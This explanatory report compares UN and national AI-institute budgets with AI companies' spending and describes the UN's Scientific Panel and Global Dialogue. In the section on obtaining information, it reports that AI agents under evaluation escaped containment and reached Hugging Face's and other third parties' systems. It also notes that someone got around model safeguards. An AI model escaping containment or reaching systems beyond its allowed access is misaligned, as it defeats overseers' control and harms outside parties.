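# How the funding gap between international institutions and AI companies limits the regulation of AI

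## International bodies, their income and the work of regulating AI

The funding gap between international institutions and AI companies is the difference between what bodies such as the United Nations (UN) can spend on governing artificial intelligence and what the companies can spend on building it. The companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it in data centres and chips, while the UN struggles to collect its members' dues. Meanwhile, demands on the UN have grown. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). More money may not be enough for international bodies to regulate AI, since a regulator also needs legal power over the companies and governments that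 are willing to let it use that power.

Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the developers are in the United States and China (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, 2026). A company's host state is the state whose law it operates under.

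### Intergovernmental organisations and their income

An intergovernmental organisation is a body that states set up by treaty or another agreement and belong to as members. It has only the powers they give it. The UN, with 193 members, is the broadest. Others have narrower jobs. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) writes technical standards for communications, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites.

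An international body can normally bind states but not companies, because a treaty creates duties for its parties and companies are not parties to it. To change what companies do, member states have to agree on a rule, write it into their own laws, and have their officials and courts apply those laws to the companies within their reach. Similarly, IAEA inspectors can enter a nuclear plant because the state concerned has agreed to admit them. The European Union is the main exception, since its members have given it the power to make laws that apply directly to companies, such as the AI Act. Inside the UN, the General Assembly can bind members on the budget but can only make recommendations on most other matters. The Security Council can bind every member state unless one of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) casts a veto.

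A host state can act on an AI company directly. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. The episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it. But no intergovernmental organisation could have issued the order, whatever its budget.

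These organisations have three sources of income. One is the assessed contribution, a yearly payment that each member state is legally required to make, in an amount set by an agreed formula. The UN levies one for its regular budget, which pays for the UN Secretariat, and another for peacekeeping. According to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026), the two formulas differ but both take account of a country's capacity to pay, and the United States and China contribute most. In 2025, however, member states paid only 76.7 per cent of the regular-budget dues for the year. The UN has few ways to make them pay beyond the rule that a state two full years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly.

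A voluntary contribution is money that a state, company or foundation chooses to give and may stop giving. The donor can earmark it, which means the organisation may spend it only on the purpose the donor names. This income can be large, but it can also fall quickly. NDTV reports that the United States under President Donald Trump has sharply reduced its voluntary funding to several UN agencies.

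Earned income is what an organisation charges for its services. The World Intellectual Property Organization, for instance, gets most of its income from fees for international patent and trademark filings. Where an organisation has paying customers, earned income is the steadiest of the three sources and leaves it less exposed to changes in its members' support. The UN's AI bodies sell nothing, so they depend on dues and gifts.

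### The four tasks of regulation

Regulating frontier AI involves four tasks: writing rules, obtaining information, testing models and enforcing. Money buys something different in each.

AI rules range from treaties and national laws to technical standards. Writing them takes money for drafters, technical advisers and delegations to the negotiations. The workload is growing fast. The ITU study group that writes security standards went from eight work items on AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to 25 in one year, according to Biometric Update. Such a standard can specify how an agent proves its identity and what records it must leave. Governments decide who has to comply, who inspects, and what happens to a company that ignores the standard.

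Obtaining information means finding out what a company is building, what its own tests have shown and what has gone wrong. Money pays for systems to receive and compare incident reports and for staff who can understand the technical material, but it cannot buy the right to demand that material. The need for that right became clear in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that its own systems had also reached third parties' systems during evaluations, after a configuration error gave them internet access. The AI systems involved had not yet reached customers, so a regulator that looked only at products on the market would not have examined them.

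AI models are tested mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers need money for computing power and for specialists to design and run the tests. Outside testers also need access to the model, which they get only if a law requires the company to provide it or the company agrees. Some governments have set up national AI institutes for this work, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which is much more than users of the finished product have.

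Enforcement means making a company comply, through an order, a fine or a ban. Money pays for investigators and for lawyers who can carry a case through years of appeals. The legal basis for enforcement varies greatly, even among the places that have one. Biometric Update cites a comparison by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, who finds binding duties in California and the European Union but a voluntary process at the US federal level.

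The same article describes an emerging division of labour. The UN offers a place to coordinate, standards bodies work out the technical detail, national governments still make and enforce binding law, and outside evaluators check whether companies comply. If this division holds, the UN will have a modest share in writing rules and a smaller one in the other three tasks. Its existing AI bodies closely fit that description.

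### What the UN's AI bodies may and may not do

Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. It could study AI and make recommendations, but it had no power to make decisions. One of its recommendations was an international scientific panel. The General Assembly took up the idea in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty, so a state that disregards it breaks no law. In it, the Assembly promised to create a scientific panel and a regular meeting on AI governance, but left their design for later.

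Costa Rica and Spain led months of negotiation over the design of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution gave them no budget of their own and asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources".

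The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. It must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and may add briefs on particular themes. This means it may set out the evidence on a risk but may not tell governments what to do about it. The Panel synthesises and analyses existing research, and the resolution does not entitle it to test a model, require a document from a company or question its staff. To protect the Panel's independence, the Assembly requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation, and bars UN employees from serving.

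The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington gives their term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, and the panel set the launch of its preliminary report for 1 July.

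In September the Panel issued a brief on the Hugging Face attack, which it counted among the clearest signs so far that people could lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update. So the Panel can react within a couple of months when it wants to, which is quick by UN standards. But OpenAI had already disclosed the events by then, and the Panel would have had no means of finding out if the companies had kept quiet.

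The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. It lasts up to two days, alternates between Geneva and New York, and takes place alongside an existing UN event. The Panel presents its report there, and the two Co-Chairs write a summary. States deliberately gave the Dialogue no power to adopt rules. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes how successive drafts weakened the planned outcome. The June 2025 draft envisaged a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The July draft replaced it with negotiations between governments on a declaration. Under the final text, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue only hold consultations on "common understandings", which will feed into a later review. The states removed the stronger outcome because they could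 not agree on it, and money played no visible part in the decision.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. But Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to bring about both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had called the two mechanisms mostly powerless before either began work. It also saw some value in them, which seems fair given their mandates, because they could set an international agenda and might produce non-binding norms that still carry weight.

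### Military AI and the Security Council

The General Assembly confined both bodies to the non-military domain. This limit is hard to apply to frontier AI, because a model that finds flaws in software is useful to both a company's security team and a military cyber unit. Chatham House asked at the outset how the new bodies would treat such dual-use technology. Military AI has a separate forum, which is also voluntary. *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (WAM, 2026) reports that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research announced the forum in October 2026, and that its plans include practical guidelines that companies may follow when they design military tools.

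The Security Council is the one UN organ that could impose obligations on states over AI. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. France, which presided, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the technology under the Council's responsibility for peace and security. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, representing the US, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The two main states that host frontier AI companies both hold vetoes, so a binding decision to constrain those companies would need their consent.

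### The calendar after December 2026

The Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026. An informal plenary is a meeting where all member states exchange views without making formal decisions. The Assembly held one on 19 June for a briefing on the Scientific Panel. According to Biometric Update, the December meeting is meant to build political support for the second Global Dialogue.

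That Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026), its Co-Chairs are Cha Ji-hoon, South Korea's UN ambassador, and Mutryce Agatha Williams, the UN ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis. They will also run the consultations on common understandings, and the results will go to the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. At that review the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that the two bodies could gain a larger role in shaping norms at the review, but that any member state may propose an AI resolution at any time.

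In November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the Panel and the Dialogue, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The vote was 79 to 57 with 42 abstentions, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*, and the full Assembly is due to consider the text in December. The draft leaves out military AI, as the 2025 resolution does. The Assembly had created both bodies by consensus fifteen months earlier, so the split may owe more to the draft's sponsor than to its subject, but it is a bad sign for agreement on anything stronger.

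At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked them to complete it within a year and to include independent ways of evaluating powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents. Other leaders have gone further and suggested a new international institution. Guterres will not be there to press for the framework, since his ten years in office end on 31 December 2026.

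As of 4 December, the UN had not chosen its next secretary-general. The Security Council has to recommend a candidate to the General Assembly, with at least nine of its 15 votes and no veto, and ten secret straw polls had not produced one. In the tenth, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, had 11 votes in favour and four against, two of them from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour and five against, one of them from a permanent member, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had seven in favour and eight against. Some diplomats speculated that an under-secretary-general might have to run the UN as a caretaker from January. That official would be responsible for the Secretariat's support to the Panel and the Dialogue in the months before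 the May meeting.

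## The budgets compared

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta plan capital expenditure of $720–740 billion in 2026, mainly on data centres and chips. The UN's regular budget for the same year is $3.45 billion, which the four companies spend in under two days. Government bodies that test frontier AI models have even smaller budgets. The American one has about $11 million for the year, which the four companies spend in roughly eight minutes.

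These ratios rely on figures that are not all directly comparable. Some are approved budgets and others are plans or requests. A few cover several years or include spending unrelated to AI.

### The UN regular budget

The General Assembly approved $3,450,426,300 for 2026, which is $270 million less than for 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. The money pays for the Secretariat's work on peace and security, sustainable development and human rights.

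*Jimoh Ibrahim-led UN Committee Considers $3.3bn Budget* (Babs-Kufeji, 2026) reports that Guterres has proposed a UN budget of $3.302 billion for 2027, or $3.408 billion with large building projects in Nairobi and Geneva. The larger figure is probably the one to compare with the 2026 budget, since the difference between them is close to the cut he announced ($40.8 million, or 1.2 per cent). The proposal covers 11,150 posts and includes $423 million for special political missions. It also adds $22 million for the health insurance of retired staff, which is twice the yearly budget of the US government's AI testing centre.

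A budget gives the UN Secretariat permission to spend, but member states still have to provide the money. In July 2026 the UN's controller said the regular budget had no money beyond August, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

The UN's regular budget excludes agencies with their own budgets, such as the ITU and UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency). It also excludes the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a separate body of mostly rich countries that works on AI policy.

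### National AI institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has the more secure funding of the two main national testing bodies. The June 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes as money for research, technical standards and testing new systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the new money to $161 million. At that rate, the earlier £240 million is worth about $322 million.

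The £240 million covers several years, and the other sum is not a yearly budget either, so any yearly figure depends on an assumption. If both sums cover the same three years, the institute has £120 million a year, or about $161 million. If it spent both sums in one year, it would have about $483 million, a safe upper limit for comparisons.

According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the same British Budget also put £40 million into a related body, the National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Adding this to the institute's funds would raise the total by about a ninth.

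The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its budget is small enough that people disagree about it by half:

- Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give $11.0 million. Both work at NIST, Gates as its budget director.
- Members of Congress, in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), give $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement. Federal Budget IQ quotes the wording that Congress attached to the law, "up to $10,000,000", so this is a ceiling.
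- The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million.

NIST's own figure seems the best to use, though the choice makes little difference at this scale. For the 2027 financial year, the administration has asked Congress for $28.0 million for CAISI, which would make its budget two and a half times as large. The same request would cut NIST as a whole from $1,847 million to $854 million. Much of the apparent cut comes from $663 million that members of Congress had directed to particular projects in 2026. Excluding those projects, NIST's budget would fall by 28 per cent.

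The centre has had trouble that a larger budget would not solve. News reports since October have called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reports that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* adds that the centre stopped publishing its assessments, though this is weaker evidence because Head Topics is an aggregator. The centre had lost two directors in 2026, one of them dismissed within days.

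### The large technology companies

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the spending plans that the four companies have given investors. In January their plans for 2026 came to at least $640 billion. By July the total had risen to $720–745 billion, and in October it was $720–740 billion. The increase since January is at least $80 billion, or 23 times the UN's regular budget. The total fell slightly in October because Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion when outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

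The four companies have already spent most of this money. They spent $207 billion between July and September, compared with $113 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Fitzgerald puts the quarter's total at a little over $210 billion. The difference is mostly in Amazon's spending, which he counts as $78.7 billion, including equipment held on finance leases, while the Financial Times counts $75.8 billion.

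Capital expenditure is an imperfect measure of spending on AI. It includes other investments, such as Amazon's warehouses, and Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. It also leaves out researchers' salaries and the electricity that runs the models. It can even miss whole data centres, such as those in Louisiana and Texas that Meta will lease from 2028 and 2029. Meta has taken a 20 per cent share in these projects, which are expected to cost $41 billion.

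Other companies are now investing at a similar pace. SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

### What "startup" covers

OpenAI and Anthropic, which people still call startups, grew on investors' money. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it was raising $40 billion. Anthropic announced that September that it had raised $13 billion in a single round, nearly four times the UN's regular budget for 2026. Both companies have grown since.

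Anthropic also said that its run rate had passed $5 billion in August 2025, up from about $1 billion at the start of that year. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company that takes in $420 million in one month has a run rate of about $5 billion. For a company growing this quickly, the run rate can be several times the revenue in its last annual accounts.

Most startups are far smaller, so a flat regulatory fee would be a much heavier burden for them. If a regulator charged every AI developer $1 million a year, the fee would have been 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 run rate. A hypothetical company with eight employees and $3 million from its first investors to last two years would lose two-thirds of that money to the fee and probably close. A firm of that size usually builds on somebody else's model, so a regulator concerned with frontier AI could exempt it without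 losing much. But the exemption would have to depend on what a company builds or earns, because an exemption for "startups" would also cover the largest developers.

The main figures are as follows. Sums in dollars for the UK use the October 2026 exchange rate.

| Body | Sum | Period or date | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intergovernmental** | | | | |
| UN regular budget | $3.45 billion | 2026 | Approved budget | IISD |
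| UN regular budget | $3.41 billion | 2027 | Proposal, with construction | Babs-Kufeji |
| **National** | | | | |
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million ($322 million) | Set in June 2025 | Total for several years | Civil Service World |
| UK AI Security Institute | £120 million ($161 million) | Announced October 2026 | Addition, not a yearly sum | HM Treasury |
| US CAISI | $11.0 million | Financial year 2026 | Yearly budget | Gates and Szakal |
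| US CAISI | $28.0 million | Financial year 2027 | Request to Congress | Gates and Szakal |
| **Large technology companies** | | | | |
| Amazon | $220 billion | 2026 | Company's spending plan | Fitzgerald |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | 2026 | Company's spending plan | Fitzgerald |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 2026 | Company's spending plan | Fitzgerald |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 2026 | Company's spending plan | Fitzgerald |
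| SpaceX | $88.1 billion | 2026 | Company's investment plan | Finance.ua |
| **Startups** | | | | |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | Announced March 2025 | Funding round | Company statement |
| Anthropic | $13 billion | Announced September 2025 | Funding round | Company statement |
| Anthropic | Over $5 billion | August 2025 | Run rate | Company statement |

### Which comparisons are fair

Budgets, revenue and capital expenditure are amounts over a period, which economists call flows. A company's market value is the price of all its shares on a given day. Economists call an amount at one moment a stock. Comparing a company's market value with an institution's annual budget can look impressive but means very little, because one is a stock and the other is a flow.

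UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, makes a well-known comparison in *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence* (2025). Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft were each worth over $3 trillion at the end of 2024, which UNCTAD calls comparable to the yearly output of Africa or the United Kingdom. It acknowledges in a footnote that output is a flow and market value a stock, and that the comparison is only illustrative. The comparison is still misleading in a debate about regulation, because a company cannot spend its market value, which is the value of shares its investors own.

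The two measures can differ widely. In October 2026, the four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after they published their quarterly results, according to Finance.ua. That is about 260 times the UN's regular budget. Investors were worried about the companies' heavy spending, but the companies still planned to spend another $232 billion by the end of the year.

UNCTAD also makes a fairer comparison, between flows of spending. It puts industry's worldwide spending on AI at more than $340 billion in 2021, compared with $1.5 billion from US government agencies outside the Defense Department and $1.1 billion from the European Commission. These public investments are in AI generally, so they are a poor measure of funding for oversight. UNCTAD also reports that China's government put $210 billion into AI-related firms over a decade. That averages $21 billion a year, six times the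 UN's regular budget, so at least one government has found large sums for AI when it wanted to build up an industry.

The UN's budget and capital expenditure are both flows, but they may still be a poor match, because the budget mostly pays for work done within the year while capital expenditure buys assets that last. About 65 per cent of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35 per cent went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. As a check, the comparison below spreads each cost over the life of the asset, as accountants would.

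What a company spends also differs from what it could spare for a regulator. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' operations brought in $498 billion, and they put $496.7 billion into buildings and equipment, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. The remaining $1.3 billion is less than half the UN's regular budget.

But the four companies are short of spare cash because they chose to invest it. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025, and nothing in the same months of 2026. They can also borrow or sell shares on a scale that no international body can approach. Alphabet has planned to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta $95 billion. Fitzgerald calculates that the four still had $62.4 billion of free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure,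 over the twelve months to September 2026. That is 18 times the UN's regular budget, and probably the best single measure of what they could pay without changing their plans.

### The UN's budget in days of company spending

The midpoint of the four companies' planned range for capital expenditure is $730 billion, or $2 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the UN's $3.45 billion regular budget in about 1.7 days, or 41 hours. The older total from the spring, about $725 billion, gives almost the same result.

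The result holds up fairly well under less favourable assumptions:

- If only 65 per cent of the spending is for AI, which is roughly the cloud business's share of Amazon's total, the UN's budget equals between two and three days.
- If the ITU, UNESCO, the OECD and other bodies together had as much again as the UN's regular budget, the combined sum would equal three and a half days.
- If all four companies split their spending as Alphabet does, and their data centres last 20 years, this year's investment costs about $92 billion for each of its early years. The UN's budget then equals about two weeks.

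The UN's yearly budget equals between two days and two weeks of AI investment, depending on the accounting, and no reasonable adjustment brings the two amounts close together.

The gap in AI spending is wider than the headline ratio. The companies spend most of their money on AI, whereas the UN's budget pays for all the Secretariat's work, including peace missions, human rights investigations, conference services and support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. If the UN spent as much as one per cent of its regular budget on AI, that would be $34.5 million, which the companies spend in 25 minutes.

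### The money for testing

The national AI institutes are a more relevant comparison because their job is to test frontier models. At $2 billion a day, the four companies spend about $83 million an hour. On the three-year assumption, the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding equals just under two hours of that spending. Even the upper limit of $483 million equals less than six hours. CAISI's $11 million equals eight minutes, and the $28 million the administration requested would equal 20 minutes.

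Together the two institutes have about $172 million a year, or one dollar for every $4,200 that the four companies invest. The British institute accounts for nearly all of it. The United States, where all four companies have their headquarters, gives its testing centre perhaps a tenth or a fifteenth of what Britain gives its institute. The American government could increase this funding without international negotiation, and for less than it spends on many minor programmes. Its $17 million increase for CAISI would equal 0.9 per cent of NIST's 2026 budget.

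Running and studying a model costs much less than building the data centres that train it, so a tester does not need to match the companies' spending. A better comparison would be with what the companies spend on testing their own models, but capital expenditure does not include their testers' salaries. The ratio of one to 4,200 therefore measures scale, and is not enough on its own to determine how large an institute should be.

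The companies' wealth directly affects the testers through hiring. Both need people who understand advanced models, and industry has long been hiring a growing share of them. UNCTAD reports that 21 per cent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and 70 per cent in 2020. Testers with a seemingly adequate budget can hire fewer specialists when competing employers have hundreds of billions of dollars to invest.

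Companies can also fill part of the gap with gifts in kind. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic are to give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for free use of their models. The government is putting £100 million into the lab. At the companies' prices, the two may contribute twice as much as the state, although providing the credits probably costs them less than £200 million.

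### How the gap has changed

Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, and they plan to spend nearly three times that in 2026. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $496.7 billion, up 93 per cent from $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025.

The UN's regular budget, by contrast, has slowly shrunk. It fell by 7 per cent in 2026, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025), and would fall by another 1.2 per cent in 2027 under Secretary-General Guterres's proposal. The General Assembly may change that, since for 2026 it approved about $200 million more than he had proposed under his reform plan.

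Based on the nine-month figures for both years, the UN's budget equalled nearly four days of the companies' spending in 2025 and slightly less than two in 2026. The drop came almost entirely from the companies' increased spending. If the Assembly had kept the budget at its 2025 level, it would still have equalled only two days of their spending in 2026. Reversing the UN's cuts would help the Secretariat in many ways but would hardly narrow the gap.

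National funding for AI testing has grown from a much lower base. In October 2026, Britain added half as much as it had set aside sixteen months earlier. If Congress grants the full request, CAISI's budget would rise by 155 per cent, a faster rate than the companies', but the increase would be only $17 million.

The revenue run rate of Anthropic, a startup, grew fivefold in the first eight months of 2025. Growth this fast makes it hard to set fees or thresholds by company size, because a firm can outgrow its category before the regulator receives the firm's next annual accounts.

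The gap will probably widen again in 2027. Amazon expects to invest "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend $1 trillion between them unless the industry slows down. At that rate, the UN's proposed budget for 2027 would equal about 30 hours of their spending. The forecast could be wrong, since Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than they took in during the third quarter and their investors have begun to object. But even if the four companies spent half as much as in 2026, their annual investment would still be more than 100 times the UN's regular budget.

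## How UN money reaches its AI work

Member states pay their UN dues into a common pool and cannot reserve any of the money for AI. Each year the General Assembly divides the pool among the Secretariat's departments. One of the smallest, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), helps run the Scientific Panel. In late 2024, Secretary-General Guterres requested $3.4 million for ODET for 2026. That would be about 0.1 percent of the year's regular budget, and ODET has many duties besides the Panel.

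UN money can run out before it reaches the AI work. Some member states pay late or not at all, and the General Assembly can give the Secretariat a new task without funding it. The Panel has faced both problems.

### The scale of assessments and the Fifth Committee

The scale of assessments sets the percentage of the regular budget that each member pays. The Assembly revises it every three years. The calculation starts from a country's national income and lowers the share of countries with heavy foreign debt or low income per person. Every member pays at least 0.001 per cent, which is about $35,000 of the 2026 budget, and no member pays more than 22 per cent.

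The United States pays the maximum share, which is $767 million for 2026, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). China owes about $635 million (20 per cent) and India $35 million (1.1 per cent). The United States and China together provide more than two-fifths of the budget, so the UN's cash position in any month depends heavily on whether they have paid. At the same rate, the American share of the $3.4 million for ODET would be about $760,000.

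A group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, first reviews the Secretary-General's requests and recommends what to approve. The Fifth Committee, on which all 193 members sit, then negotiates the budget before the full Assembly votes on it. The process is slow. According to IISD, the Fifth Committee worked on the 2026 budget from 6 October to 30 December 2025, holding 20 plenary meetings and finishing two days before the budget year began.

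### What a new mandate costs

Rule 153 of the Assembly's rules of procedure requires the Secretary-General to estimate what a resolution will cost before the Assembly votes on it. The Fifth Committee must also have a chance to explain, before the vote, how the resolution would affect the budget.

The Assembly's panel on the effects of nuclear war went through this procedure. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity, much like the members of the AI Panel, and must produce one comprehensive report. The United Nations' *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) estimated the panel's cost at $61,400 in 2025, $109,800 in 2026 and $128,900 in 2027, about $300,000 in all, with no new staff posts. The first year's money was for videoconferencing ($46,000), the Chair's travel ($9,500) and webcasts ($5,900). The later years' estimates added translation into the UN's six official languages,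 first of a 15,000-word document and then of a 40,000-word one.

The estimate also had to cover whether the Secretariat could absorb the cost. It identified no existing work for 2025 that the Secretariat could drop or postpone, so it included a request for extra money, which might come from a contingency fund the UN keeps for new mandates. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) reached the same conclusion about a single report on military AI, estimated to cost $161,100.

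For the Scientific Panel on AI, the UN General Assembly instead asked for support "within existing resources". The Fifth Committee therefore had no new spending to approve, and the Secretariat had to take staff and money from elsewhere. The AI Panel has nearly twice as many members as the nuclear panel and has to report every year. It is hard to see why the Secretariat could absorb the AI Panel's costs when, nine months earlier, it could not absorb $61,400.

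At the UN's own prices, one meeting and one report a year might cost the AI Panel around $200,000, before paying any staff. Several UN estimates from late 2024 put translation into all the official languages at about $2.88 a word, or about $58,000 for a 20,000-word annual report. The Secretariat allowed between $3,300 and $4,400 per trip for other expert groups, so bringing all 40 members together once would cost between $130,000 and $180,000. The total is small even for the UN, so cost is probably not why the states left it out. The clause may have made consensus easier, because governments opposed to new UN spending had nothing to object to.

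The Assembly sometimes acts before it has a full cost estimate. On 21 September 2024, one day before it adopted the Pact for the Future, the Secretariat told members that 16 paragraphs of the Pact and its annexes would need money, but the amounts came later. According to the United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), Guterres asked for $8.5 million for 2025, including $3.3 million for the Global Digital Compact. Of that $3.3 million, $2.7 million was for ODET, and the rest was for a working group on data governance and administrative costs such as office alterations. The request contained no separate sum for the Scientific Panel, although the Compact had promised to create one. States had not yet designed the Panel, so there was little to cost. By the time they had designed it, in August 2025, they had ruled out new money.

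### Guterres's answer and the Panel's secretariat

In February 2026 Guterres held a press conference to present his 40 nominees for the Panel. Sherwin Bryce-Pease, a South African broadcaster, read him the clause about existing resources and asked how a system with no money would support the Panel. According to the UN transcript, Guterres was sure there were "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" because the Panel's purpose was of global interest. He also expected member states to pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules. He replied that "obligations are obligations" when Bryce-Pease asked why he thought the United States would pay.

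The UN General Assembly changed an important financial rule in June, and the United States made a large payment in September. Both helped the organization as a whole, but neither gave the Panel any money of its own.

Guterres said that ODET, the ITU and UNESCO would each provide staff for the Panel's secretariat, and that his technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, would coordinate them. He didn't say how many staff there would be or what they would cost. The ITU and UNESCO have their own budgets, so they can lend staff at no cost to the UN's regular budget, but they then have to manage without those people or pay for replacements.

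In Resolution 79/325, the General Assembly also told the Secretariat to draw on the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, through which UN bodies coordinate their work. The ITU and UNESCO provide that group's secretariat with extrabudgetary money, according to the United Nations report on the Pact's costs. Extrabudgetary money comes from outside the regular budget and is mostly voluntary. So some of the "existing resources" the Assembly told the Secretariat to rely on were already voluntary contributions.

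Neither the resolution nor Guterres gave a separate budget for the Panel, so its real cost is hard to work out. The request for ODET works out at about $196,000 a post in 2026, which is a guide to staff costs. If the three organisations together lent the Panel ten people, to take an illustrative number, their time would be worth about $2 million a year, far more than the cost of meetings and translation.

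New money can come from donors. The resolution invites states, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary contributions, including travel support for participants from developing countries, and requires that these contributions be public. An AI company may therefore help pay for the Panel.

### The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies

ODET grew out of the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, which depended on voluntary contributions to fund its posts. The office received $5.3 million between January 2021 and November 2024. The European Union gave the most, $1.8 million, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private American donor, gave $1.5 million. At the end of November 2024, the office had 11 positions. Two were vacant and three were for junior officers on a separate programme.

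Guterres wanted to strengthen the office by moving six of its posts to the regular budget and adding ten. He requested $2,691,700 for 2025 and $3,436,900 for 2026. The 2025 request was lower because he assumed half the new posts would be vacant that year.

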